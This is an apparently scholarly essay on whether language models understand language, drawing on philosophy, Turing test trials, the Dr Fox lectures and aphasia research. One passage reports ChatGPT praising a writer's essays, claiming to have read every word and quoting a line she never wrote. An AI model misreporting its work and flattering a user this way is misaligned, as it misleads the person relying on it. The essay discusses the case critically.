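The equation "force equals mass times acceleration" doesn't quite define any of its three terms, but someone who can use it knows something about all of them, even if they have no idea what mass ultimately is.

Text can reveal such relations because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity produced. They cite research in which a model trained only on text recovered many of the similarities people see between colours. Other researchers matched words across languages without any example translations, using only the relations among the words in each language. This suggests that the easier of Harnad's two dictionary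 tasks is possible. Bender and Koller had conceded that very accurate translation learned in this way would seem to contradict their conclusion, but added that translation might not require understanding.

However, a set of relations can fit more than one subject. The equation for voltage, V = I × R, has the same form as the equation for force, F = m × a, so we can't tell from the form alone which quantity is meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar objection about the word "and". A sentence of the form "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, but the same pattern describes an electrical circuit that switches on only when both inputs are on. They argue that the pattern doesn't give "and" a meaning unless something else gives the parts a meaning.

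This problem is serious for a single equation but smaller for a whole language. Force is also related to weight, engines and bruises in ways that voltage is not. The more relations there are, the harder it is to find another subject that fits them all. It is hard to see how Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imaginary community could write everything we write and mean something wildly different, unless its world had much the same structure as ours.

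Text alone may leave some ambiguity, but a little outside information could remove it. If we know the distance between every pair of towns in a flat country, we can draw a map, but we can't tell which way is north or whether we have drawn a mirror image. Once we learn the true positions of three towns that aren't in a line, we can place all the others. Piantadosi and Hill report that language models similarly needed only a few examples to match the relations they had learned from text to the real ones.

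The argument from words like "justice" is less convincing. We can learn such words from other words because some of those are connected to things we have seen and done, which is how Harnad thought a dictionary could be useful. It doesn't follow that every word could get its meaning that way. Piantadosi and Hill make a weaker claim. They treat reference as one part of a word's conceptual role, important for some words and not for others. They say the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks the part about what coconuts look like, just as people had part of the meaning of "water" before they knew its chemical composition.

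### Meaningful words and speakers who understand them

A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is as meaningful as the original, and nobody thinks that the photocopier understands it. So it is one question whether a system's output means anything and another whether the system understands what it means. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, answer yes to the first and deliberately leave the second alone. They start from three claims that can't all be true:

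1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. Words are meaningful only if whoever produces them intends to communicate something.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third, and regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić reject the second because they think it is false even of people. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might say "rats" by mistake, and so say something false about rats without intending to mention them. Or a doctor might accidentally send a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm." A nurse who then tests a patient has understood what the message meant but misunderstood what the doctor wanted.

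According to Stone and Stojnić, something is a particular word because of the process that selects it and a history that links it to earlier uses. When people speak, this process is largely automatic. A language model learns to separate the "racket" that occurs near "tennis" from the one that occurs near "din", and selects between them when it writes. They compare the model to a chess program, whose moves are real chess moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

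Their view makes it easier to say what is wrong with a bad answer. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised the essays, told her it was reading every word and quoted a line about Instagram. But it hadn't retrieved the essays, and she had never written the line. We can call its reply false only if the reply meant something. Similarly, Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". The software had no intention of accusing him, but he was arrested because of what the Hebrew words mean.

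Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that people reading a chatbot's words pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker produced them. They call the result "ersatz" meaning and accept that people can gain knowledge from it. But their view also implies that when a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with the word "bats", there is no fact about whether the word refers to animals or sports equipment. Stone and Stojnić's account seems more plausible here, though it depends on their disputed claim that speakers' intentions aren't needed to determine what words mean.

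Even if a model's sentences are meaningful, the doctor with a perplexing case learns very little about the model from that. Stone and Stojnić call meaning a "low bar" and say that a mindless program could clear it by retrieving passages and stitching them together with simple paraphrases. If a system is equally likely to produce meaningful sentences whether or not it understands them, the fact that they are meaningful is no evidence of understanding.

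The externalist reply has the same limitation. Luke can refer to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him or his work, because reference requires so little. Mandelkern and Linzen also set aside whether a model itself refers to things, and consider only whether its words do. Their argument may satisfy someone who thinks that understanding requires the right causal history, but it doesn't show that a language model has the abilities or the inner model that other accounts require.

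The conceptual-role reply has more to do with understanding. If a model has learned how a disease relates to its causes, symptoms and treatments, it has at least part of the understanding the doctor wants to know about. Piantadosi and Hill recognise that we can't tell whether a model has learned these relations from the kind of data it was trained on. We have to find out how its internal states relate to one another.

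### Pictures, tools and computers

Many current models learn from pictures as well as text, and some can run programs, open files and read the results. Bender and Koller's argument was not meant to cover such systems. They imagined giving a model a huge amount of English text and a separate collection of unlabelled photographs, then asking it how many dogs in a picture were jumping. The model would fail because nothing connected the words to the pictures. Captions provide a connection, and Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn meaning from such data, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend.

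Searle answered the robot reply by arguing that a camera only supplies more symbols. Harnad instead objected that people who talked of simply hooking a computer up to a camera were ignoring the hardest part, which was picking out the horses. A network that learns to recognise horses in photographs largely does this, and in roughly the way he suggested. But he wanted words to be built up from the senses, whereas a model may learn most of its words from text and match some of them to pictures later. Piantadosi and Hill see no problem with this order, because they think new senses enrich meanings that the model already has.

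Bender and Koller also doubt that children learn language just by being exposed to it. In one experiment they cite, infants learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Television has pictures, so the infants apparently needed another person to interact with. This is good evidence about infants, but it doesn't show that every learner needs interaction, and a language model is trained on far more language than an infant hears.

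Using a computer may make a bigger difference than seeing pictures, at least for some words. Bender and Koller allow that people can talk about abstract worlds such as bank accounts and file systems. When a model deletes a file, lists the folder's contents and finds the file gone, it is dealing directly with what the word "file" refers to, which the octopus never did with a coconut. It can also run a Java program and see the output, which was missing from Bender and Koller's example.

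Stone and Stojnić argue that retrieved documents, the results of other programs and step-by-step reasoning all restrict what a chatbot writes, but don't make it any better at recognising what the user needs to know. Its output still depends on what training has rewarded, so they find it even harder to credit such systems with an intention to communicate. This is a reason to doubt that the model means anything by what it tells the user, but not that it has learned what happens to files.

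Contact with the world isn't enough for understanding either, since a thermostat responds to the temperature of a room without understanding it. A model trained on X-rays may reliably apply the word "fracture" to fractures, but a doctor would still need to know whether it can connect a fracture with the fall that caused it, the disease that weakened the bone, and the treatment that might prevent another fracture.

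## Conversation trials with human judges

Turing expected a good examiner to catch a machine that had only memorised its lines, but the first people to converse with a machine were much less demanding. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA that answered typed sentences using simple rules. It searched each sentence for a keyword, matched the words around it to a pattern, and put some of them into a ready-made reply. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA could pick out the word between "you" and "me" and answer "What makes you think I hate you?" If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

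ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can say very little without seeming ignorant. Weizenbaum pointed out that if a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Users read meaning into ELIZA's replies, as A did when the octopus praised her catapult. They did this even when they knew they were typing to a program. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists suggested using such programs to treat patients. These reactions alarmed Weizenbaum, who became a prominent critic of AI and wrote that brief contact with a simple program could produce delusions in quite normal people.

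In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges at a contest in London that it was human. The organisers called this a pass because Turing had predicted that, by 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges could attribute its odd English and patchy knowledge to his age and nationality. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes asking it whether it read *The New Yorker*. It replied that it had read so many books that it couldn't remember which ones. When it couldn't follow the conversation, which Marcus says was most of the time, it changed the subject, asked a question or made a joke. This is close to the "bag of tricks" that Block imagined. It worked on some judges for five minutes, but the contest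 was far less serious than the test McDermott had in mind.

### A person and a machine side by side

The 73% figure for GPT-4.5, which first circulated in 2025, comes from a much more careful set of trials. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge use a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time. After up to five minutes, the judge decided which one was human and gave a reason. Jones and Bergen ran the experiment with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, then repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They later ran a third experiment with 205 people and 15-minute conversations. They preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

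The researchers told every language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. They also gave it recent news and the instructions the human participants had received. In some games they added a persona, telling the model to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA to check that judges were paying attention, since a machine could score 50% if the judges were just guessing. The table gives the share of five-minute games in which judges took the machine for the human.

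| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges who can't tell a machine from a person should pick the machine as the human about half the time, so both models with the persona passed. This held in the longer, 15-minute games, where judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time and LLaMA 56%, while ELIZA's rate fell to 17%.

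GPT-4.5 scored 73%, higher than the 50% that a perfect imitation of a person would score. Judges noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the people but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. They add that the human participants might have done as well if they had also been told to play a slangy introvert.

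Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had in mind, in only 12%. The most common reasons they gave for their decisions concerned a partner's writing style (27%), such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Some just said they could tell. Even ELIZA's successes often had little to do with seeming clever, and some judges thought it was human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

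Dennett's defence of the test relied on a judge being able to ask about anything, but a judge in a typical five-minute game sent each partner only about four messages. A machine that can handle 90% of a judge's questions has a 66% chance of handling four in a row, compared with 0.5% for fifty. In the 15-minute games, judges typically sent about 11 messages, which lowers the chance to 31%. Small talk also tests very few of the abilities Dennett had in mind.

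### What the persona changed

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36% to 73%, though the model's parameters and goal were the same in both conditions. A few lines about slang and shyness are much more likely to have changed how the model came across than to have doubled how much it understood. Its failure without the persona is therefore poor evidence that it lacks understanding, and its success with the persona is poor evidence that it understands much beyond how to hold a casual chat.

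Showing understanding can even count against a machine in this game. Judges were among the most accurate when they picked a partner as human because the partner didn't know something that any AI should know. A model that gave an excellent account of a rare liver disease would reveal that it was a machine. Turing hinted at this with his example of a machine that gets a sum wrong, but in 1950 a machine's main difficulty was going to be seeming clever enough. Now it also has to hide some of its abilities. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is.

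Marcus goes further and calls it a test of human gullibility. He points out that ChatGPT did no better than ELIZA without a persona, and he regards the persona as one more trick. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks can't be the whole explanation, because a machine has to seem more human than the actual person in the other window. I don't think this reply works as it stands, because if both partners can keep up a pleasant conversation and the judge decides on spelling, the machine can win on spelling alone.

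But Marcus overlooks the ability needed to use a persona. ELIZA could not have acted on one. A language model has to turn a short description in ordinary English into suitable and mutually consistent replies to questions that nobody listed in advance. On an account that equates understanding with ability, this takes some grasp of how young people talk and what they would know, though that isn't the subject the doctor wants to know about.

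### A persona that the model wrote

Bergen also suggested that models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out *how* to appear humanlike. A trial in Finland casts doubt on this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write the persona itself. It proposed a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who aims to seem ordinary, not intelligent or helpful. This person sometimes forgets details, answers evasively, jokes and changes their mind. The model had arrived at several of Goostman's methods without anyone suggesting them. (The researchers added one instruction, to match the length of the human's answer.)

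They had predicted that judges would do better than chance, because models learn from much less Finnish than English and spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Judges could ask whatever they liked, with no time limit, and games took 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 final judgements, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. This is very close to chance, but the sample was so small that the true rate of correct judgements could plausibly be from about 35% to 68%.

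The judges' reasons are more informative than the total. One judge asked what advice the two partners would give their 10-year-old selves. The judge decided that the human was the one who left out a comma and used a Finnish word roughly like "gonna", not the one who recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. Judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer in 23 of their question-by-question judgements, and were right in only 2. In earlier games of this kind, where one person pretended to belong to another's social group, language had been the most reliable clue for exposing the impostor. It misled judges here because the model had learned to write colloquially.

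A result like this depends on what judges believe about machines, and it could change once they learn that slang is easy to fake. Judges might also get worse if people lower their standards to make machines seem clever, as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier fears. The result may also depend on the subject. Segersven and Henttonen describe a trial with rock climbers in which a model used the slang and got the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

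### Would a stricter trial catch the machine?

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, blame the design of the early trials for the models' success. They object that Jones and Bergen's conversations were short and that participants switched between judging and being judged, took no quiz to check that they understood the task, and earned no bonus for getting it right. They also argue that a machine should never score above 50% in a well-run test.

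Researchers tested the same model in two versions of a conversation test to see how much the design matters. In the simple version, a judge talked to one partner for two minutes. In the stricter version, a judge who had passed a quiz compared a person and a machine for five minutes, and both the judge and the person received a bonus if the judge was right. When the model had instructions to act human, judges identified it as a machine 44% of the time in the simple version and 71% in the stricter one. Without those instructions, the figures were 68% and 93%.

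So a test's design can make a large difference, although we can't tell which of the changes mattered most. But the model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one four-hundredth as many parameters as the LLaMA model Jones and Bergen used. Judges may have caught it because it was weak. Rahimov and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced systems might give different results. They also cite a trial without a time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. The lack of a time limit alone can't explain that result, since newer models passed in 15-minute games in the United States and much longer ones in Finland.

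The complaint about scores above 50% seems mistaken. Real people also differ in how human they seem in a text chat, and one who matched a judge's expectations would win more than half of their games against other people, even in a sound experiment. The complaint about bonuses is stronger. Nobody has yet shown that expert judges of the kind Rapaport calls incredulous would do no better than chance against a leading model if they were well paid and had hours to spare. Passing a test with such judges would be evidence of a much wider range of abilities.

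### The lecture by Dr Fox

All the judges in these games knew that one partner was a machine. Most listeners aren't looking for an impostor, and a well-known 1973 experiment tested how much they notice. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and gave him a lecture to deliver on game theory and the education of physicians. According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* (1977), they had deliberately filled the lecture with contradictions, errors of logic and references to unrelated topics. The actor presented it with warmth and humour, then took questions.

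Armstrong (1980) reports that the audiences totalled 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They found the lecture clear and stimulating, and none of them realised it was nonsense.

The actor who played Dr Fox was posturing, but he did understand English, timing and how to hold a room. The audience mistook his skill as a lecturer for knowledge of game theory, which few of them could have checked. A mathematician would probably have exposed him with one or two questions. Chen and colleagues' advice to specify the target of understanding applies to people as much as to machines.

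One of the experiment's authors later pointed out that nobody had tested whether the audience learned anything, so it couldn't show that they only felt they had learned. Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, therefore brought the actor back to record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lectures contained 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, and he delivered each version once in a lively way and once flatly. Each of 207 students watched one recording, rated it and took a 26-question test.

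| Points in the lecture | Rating, lively | Rating, flat | Test score, lively | Test score, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 48.7 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 35.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 34.4 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

When the actor was dull, students rated the lecture with 14 points much lower than the one with 26. When he was lively, the ratings hardly differed, even though students who heard less content scored lower on the test. His lively delivery hid the missing content, but it also seems to have helped, since students did better on the test after a lively lecture than after a dull one with the same content. They may have learned more or just tried harder.

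In people, a lively delivery may also be some evidence of knowledge, because lecturers often speak more easily about things they know well. Readers of a language model are closer to the students who watched the lively lectures, and can't count on being able to tell from a halting explanation that the content has little substance.

### Length and confidence in AI explanations

Similar experiments on AI advice have varied its length and how confident it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with language models' answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers had chosen questions of varying difficulty, so that the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People were generally too confident in the models on the multiple-choice questions.

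The participants were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they read the models' ordinary explanations, they rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which the participants couldn't see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. So the models contained useful information about their own reliability that didn't come through in what they wrote.

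In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models begin their answers by saying they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They also varied the length of the explanations, from a single sentence of about nine words to longer versions with a median of up to 115 words. People trusted an answer more when the model sounded surer and when the explanation was longer, even though the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In terms of the odds formula, they treated the additional prose as evidence even though its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

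The participants were members of the public judging questions most of them couldn't answer. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, are now old. The experiments also varied length and stated confidence, not fluency, since even the shortest answers were grammatical. The experiments don't show that a physician would react the same way to a modern model's advice. But a doctor facing a disease she has never seen may be in a similar position to the participants, because she can't easily check the explanation against what she already knows.

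Confident wording became useful when it matched the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues selected cases in which an answer included "I am not sure" when the model's probability was low and "I am sure" when it was high. In those cases, people's confidence in the answers better matched how often the answers were right, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, though, because they didn't know enough to correct the model.

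## Language and thought coming apart in people

People learned to treat sensible speech as a sign of understanding by talking to one another, so it should be most reliable in people. It usually works, because ordinary conversation draws on what speakers know, how they reason and what they want. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) nevertheless call it a fallacy to conclude that anything good at language must also be good at thinking. Brain damage can take away one ability and largely spare the other.

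### Fluent speech with impaired understanding

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, most often a stroke. In 1874 the German neurologist Carl Wernicke described a form, now called Wernicke's aphasia, that leaves speech fluent but makes it hard to understand other people. It accounts for 15% of aphasia cases soon after a stroke and 5% a year later, according to *Speech and Language Therapists' Views and Experiences*. People with it may speak in long sentences full of wrong or invented words, often without noticing. The NIDCD, a US government institute that studies communication disorders, gives an example that begins "You know that smoodle pinkered, and that I want to get him round".

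The sentence keeps the rhythm and much of the grammar of English, but it is incoherent, and nobody would mistake it for a good answer to any question. Milder cases are more informative. *Audiovisual integration of speech in a patient with Broca's Aphasia* also describes MK, a Danish speaker with Wernicke's aphasia who could say simple, sensible sentences such as "Actually I feel very good." He scored 48 out of 60 on spoken questions, but got "Is a dog larger than a horse?" wrong. He could follow the instruction "Point with the pen to the book" but not "Point to the book with the pen", because he always used the objects in the order he heard them.

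MK may still have known how big horses are. His difficulty was with grammar, and he might have answered correctly if he had been shown a picture. *Verbal auditory agnosia in a patient with traumatic brain injury* describes a clearer example of the same problem. A 65-year-old man couldn't follow spoken commands after a head injury, but he spoke sensibly and understood written sentences. Someone who tested him only by talking to him could have concluded that he understood nothing.

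People with semantic dementia, a degenerative brain disease, come closer to speaking fluently without knowledge of the subject. Mahowald and colleagues report that patients can still speak but lose general knowledge, such as the fact that pumpkins are typically orange. They have trouble even when this knowledge is tested only with pictures, so the loss is not limited to words.

Williams syndrome is a genetic condition that causes varying degrees of intellectual disability. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, say that people with it have close to typical language and an intact ability to process words and build sentences. In 1998 the psychologists Susan Johnson and Susan Carey tested what people with the syndrome knew about animals. They knew roughly as many facts as children with similar verbal ability, but their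 grasp of what it means to be alive or to die was closer to that of six-year-olds. They had learned many facts without the ideas that connect them. If understanding means seeing how the parts of a subject fit together, this is better evidence of fluency without understanding than Wernicke's aphasia provides.

Children with hyperlexia, many of whom are autistic, read words aloud far better than they understand them. Norman and Margaret Silberberg named the condition in 1967 after studying such children. A child with hyperlexia might read a newspaper article aloud correctly but be unable to say what it was about. This is evidence about reading aloud, not about conversation, because the child didn't compose the sentences.

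### Reasoning without grammar

Global aphasia affects both speaking and understanding, and can leave someone with only a few words. Some people with severe aphasia can still play chess or do arithmetic. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues studied three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. When the men heard a sentence such as "The man killed the lion", they did no better than chance at choosing between a picture of that event and one with the roles reversed. Varley and colleagues then gave them arithmetic problems in which order also matters, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59.

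| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken sentences to pictures (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtraction in both orders (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Adding and subtracting fractions (out of 30) | 27 | 27 | 20 |
| Sums with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The bracket problems tested whether the men could handle one expression inside another, as grammar often requires. For example, 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. Only 7 of the men's 52 wrong answers were of this kind.

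The men still had some language. Each could match about 60 of 66 spoken words to the right pictures. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes S.A. and P.R. as having global aphasia, but they had most clearly lost grammar. The results therefore show that an adult can calculate without working grammar, but not that anyone could learn arithmetic without language. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training, and Varley and colleagues acknowledge that number words and grammar may help children learn arithmetic.

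Some people with severe aphasia can still work out what others think. In a typical false-belief test, the patient sees that a familiar container holds something unexpected and has to work out what a newcomer will expect to find. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning* describes PH, who had severe grammatical problems but did almost perfectly on tests like this, and on a non-verbal version that required working out what one person believes about another's belief. Fedorenko and colleagues cite further cases of people with severe aphasia who could reason about causes, follow logical arguments and find their way around.

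Many people with severe aphasia also have cognitive impairments beyond language. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes a study of 17 people with global aphasia, some of whom had almost normal abilities apart from language while others had severe cognitive impairments. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* notes that, across several series of patients, those with global aphasia had the worst problems with numbers.

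In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (2015), Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues compared 37 people with aphasia after a stroke with 23 stroke patients without it. On a task that involved arranging pictures into a story, those with aphasia scored 35% on average and the others 61%. The two groups did about equally well at matching faces. The five people with Wernicke's aphasia had the lowest scores on the story task. Baldo and colleagues suggest that inner speech helps people reason.

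Language may well help, but strokes also damage neighbouring areas that have nothing to do with language. The patients with aphasia had lost about four times as much brain tissue, and although Baldo and colleagues adjusted for the amount, they couldn't fully adjust for its location. The correlation between comprehension and the story task was also only 0.27, so comprehension accounts for about 7% of the variation in story-task scores.

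Even with these averages, the three men's arithmetic shows that reasoning doesn't require grammar, because one person who reasons well without it is enough. The averages are still useful for guessing how well a particular patient reasons, since patients who understand speech badly are somewhat more likely than others to reason badly too.

### What brain scans add

Researchers can look for the same separation in healthy people. Functional MRI shows which parts of the brain are working harder by tracking changes in blood flow. A volunteer first reads sentences and strings of made-up words, and the areas that respond more to the sentences are that person's language network. The researchers then give the volunteer a different task and measure activity in the same areas.

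According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the brain's language areas show little activity when people do mathematics or formal logic, read computer code, or think about what somebody else believes. Other networks handle these tasks. Evidence from aphasia complements brain scans, which can show that an area is active during a task but not that the task depends on it. For example, the study of S.A. and P.R. found that making sense of pictured events recruits the language network but doesn't require it.

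Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *What does it mean to understand language?* that the brain's language network achieves only shallow understanding on its own. The network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog. They think deep understanding requires the network to pass information to other parts of the brain, which build models of the people, objects and places that a sentence describes. They acknowledge that the evidence for this is so far clear only for thinking about other minds.

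Casto and colleagues suggest that shallow understanding may be enough to exchange pleasantries with a doctor's receptionist. It would presumably not be enough to do the doctor's work.

### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues used this research to separate two abilities people expect from a language model. Formal competence is command of the language itself. It includes knowing that "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It depends on abilities that aren't specific to language, including reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people mean.

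They thought models had nearly human-level formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones, and GPT-4 still struggled with large numbers. Models could handle the form of a sentence like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but have trouble inferring that if the syntax improves, the semantics does too.

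The gap is now much smaller. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that leading models have matched or exceeded people on benchmarks in graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, although small changes to a task can still sharply reduce their performance. Mahowald has also changed his view in response to the evidence. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, write that it is hard to maintain that the most advanced models don't understand language at all, even if they understand it differently from people.

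Futrell and Mahowald give the example of a question that critics had used to test models' grammar. If "glart" is both a kind of alien and a verb for pleasing, is "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" grammatical? Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics had intended, and added that the aliens' roles would change if "glart" worked like the Spanish "me gusta" instead of the English "please". Futrell and Mahowald don't generally recommend judging models by single prompts, but the reply is hard to reconcile with the idea that models handle only familiar wording.

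This progress doesn't refute the 2023 argument, because Mahowald and colleagues never said that functional competence was out of reach. They argued that learning to predict the next word didn't seem to be enough, and that models would need or benefit from separate mechanisms for language and reasoning. Developers have since relied heavily on further training. Casto and colleagues add that models trained only on text can develop specialised parts without anyone building them in. The distinction is still useful, because a model could understand every word of a medical question and still have a poor grasp of the disease.

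### How far the cases carry over to machines

The clinical cases are evidence that people can speak easily and grammatically without understanding. They are much weaker evidence that people can hold a long, sensible and accurate conversation without it, because they rarely include one. MK spoke in short sentences and had trouble with simple comparisons. A child with hyperlexia can read a medical textbook aloud but can't answer a patient's questions about it. A language model may give a doctor ten apt replies about a rare disease, but none of these cases shows a person doing that with no grasp of medicine.

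No patient has learned from trillions of words of text, as language models have. A person without understanding may run out of sensible things to say long before a model would, so the lack of patients who talk sensibly without understanding doesn't show that a machine couldn't.

Language also fails differently in people and in language models. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) reports that models trained only to predict text can write implausible sentences, such as one about a cat barking at a dog, but struggle to write meaningless ones. People with severe Wernicke's aphasia produce meaningless sentences without trying. Brain damage can disrupt a person's choice of words but spare their ability to build sentences. A language model learns grammar and sensible word choice together from the same text, so there is little reason to expect it to fail in the same way.

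Healthy people who have memorised the right sentences make a better comparison. Unlike Dr Fox, who talked nonsense, the students whom the physicist Richard Feynman taught in Brazil in the early 1950s gave correct answers. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he recalls asking them how to find the direction in which a strip of polaroid film polarises light. Nobody knew, although the students could define Brewster's angle as the angle at which light reflecting off a medium is completely polarised, and could state the direction of that polarisation. Feynman told them to look through the film at the light reflecting off the bay outside the window. It hadn't occurred to them that the "medium" in their definition could be water.

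Another student correctly calculated how far a slab of transparent material would shift a ray of light. Feynman then asked what would happen to the image of something on the table if he looked at it through a book made of glass and tilted the book. The student said the image would turn, although his calculation implied it would only move sideways. Both times, Feynman asked for something the students had already said, but in terms of an object instead of the textbook's words.

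Unlike most of the clinical cases, these students were fully fluent, and what they said was accurate. A single change in a question's wording was enough to show the limits of their recitation. An examiner would need a less familiar question to test a language model, which has probably read many versions of the textbook problem and may well have read Feynman's story about the bay.

Feynman's account is also evidence against blaming the students' trouble on books themselves. A professor there whom he had singled out as good at physics said he had studied during the war, when all his own professors had left the university, and had learned everything just by reading.

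## Tests built to tell understanding from imitation

Feynman exposed his students' lack of understanding by keeping the physics of a question and changing its words. Researchers test language models this way too, and they also do the opposite, changing the substance of a question while keeping most of its words. Suppose a model reads about a patient with an infection and recommends penicillin. The recommendation should stay the same if a researcher changes the patient's name, but it should change if the researcher adds that the patient is allergic to penicillin. A model that responds only to surface features of the case will tend to get one of these wrong.

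A pair of questions like this can be much better evidence than one fluent answer. In the doctor's example, a fluent answer had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 if the alternative was a trained imitator. If a system has to get both the original case and the altered one right, an imitator might manage it with probability 0.06 and a system with understanding with probability 0.8. The ratio would then be about 13. (These numbers are invented too.)

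Researchers can also remove the material a model is supposed to understand, such as the passage in a multiple-choice reading test. If the model still does well, it is getting its answers from something else, such as cues in the answer options. In these tests, "All above choices are correct" is often the right answer. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, point out that models trained on such tests came to favour this option even when it was wrong.

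Older networks often relied on shallow rules. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who had seen only simpler sentences might instead move the first auxiliary verb, which gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" In 2018, McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks, an older design, learned a rule based on word order instead of sentence structure. But Futrell and Mahowald report that in 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training objective. Their models learned the structural rule, so the data did not make the word-order rule inevitable.

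### Defining a concept and using it

A person can show they know what a haiku is by answering a few questions, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner will soon notice. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, used this idea to work out when an exam designed for people is also a fair test of a model.

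They call a set of questions S a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly and still misunderstand the concept. If H is the set of ways in which people interpret the concept, and f* is the correct interpretation, then:

if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every question x in S, then f = f*

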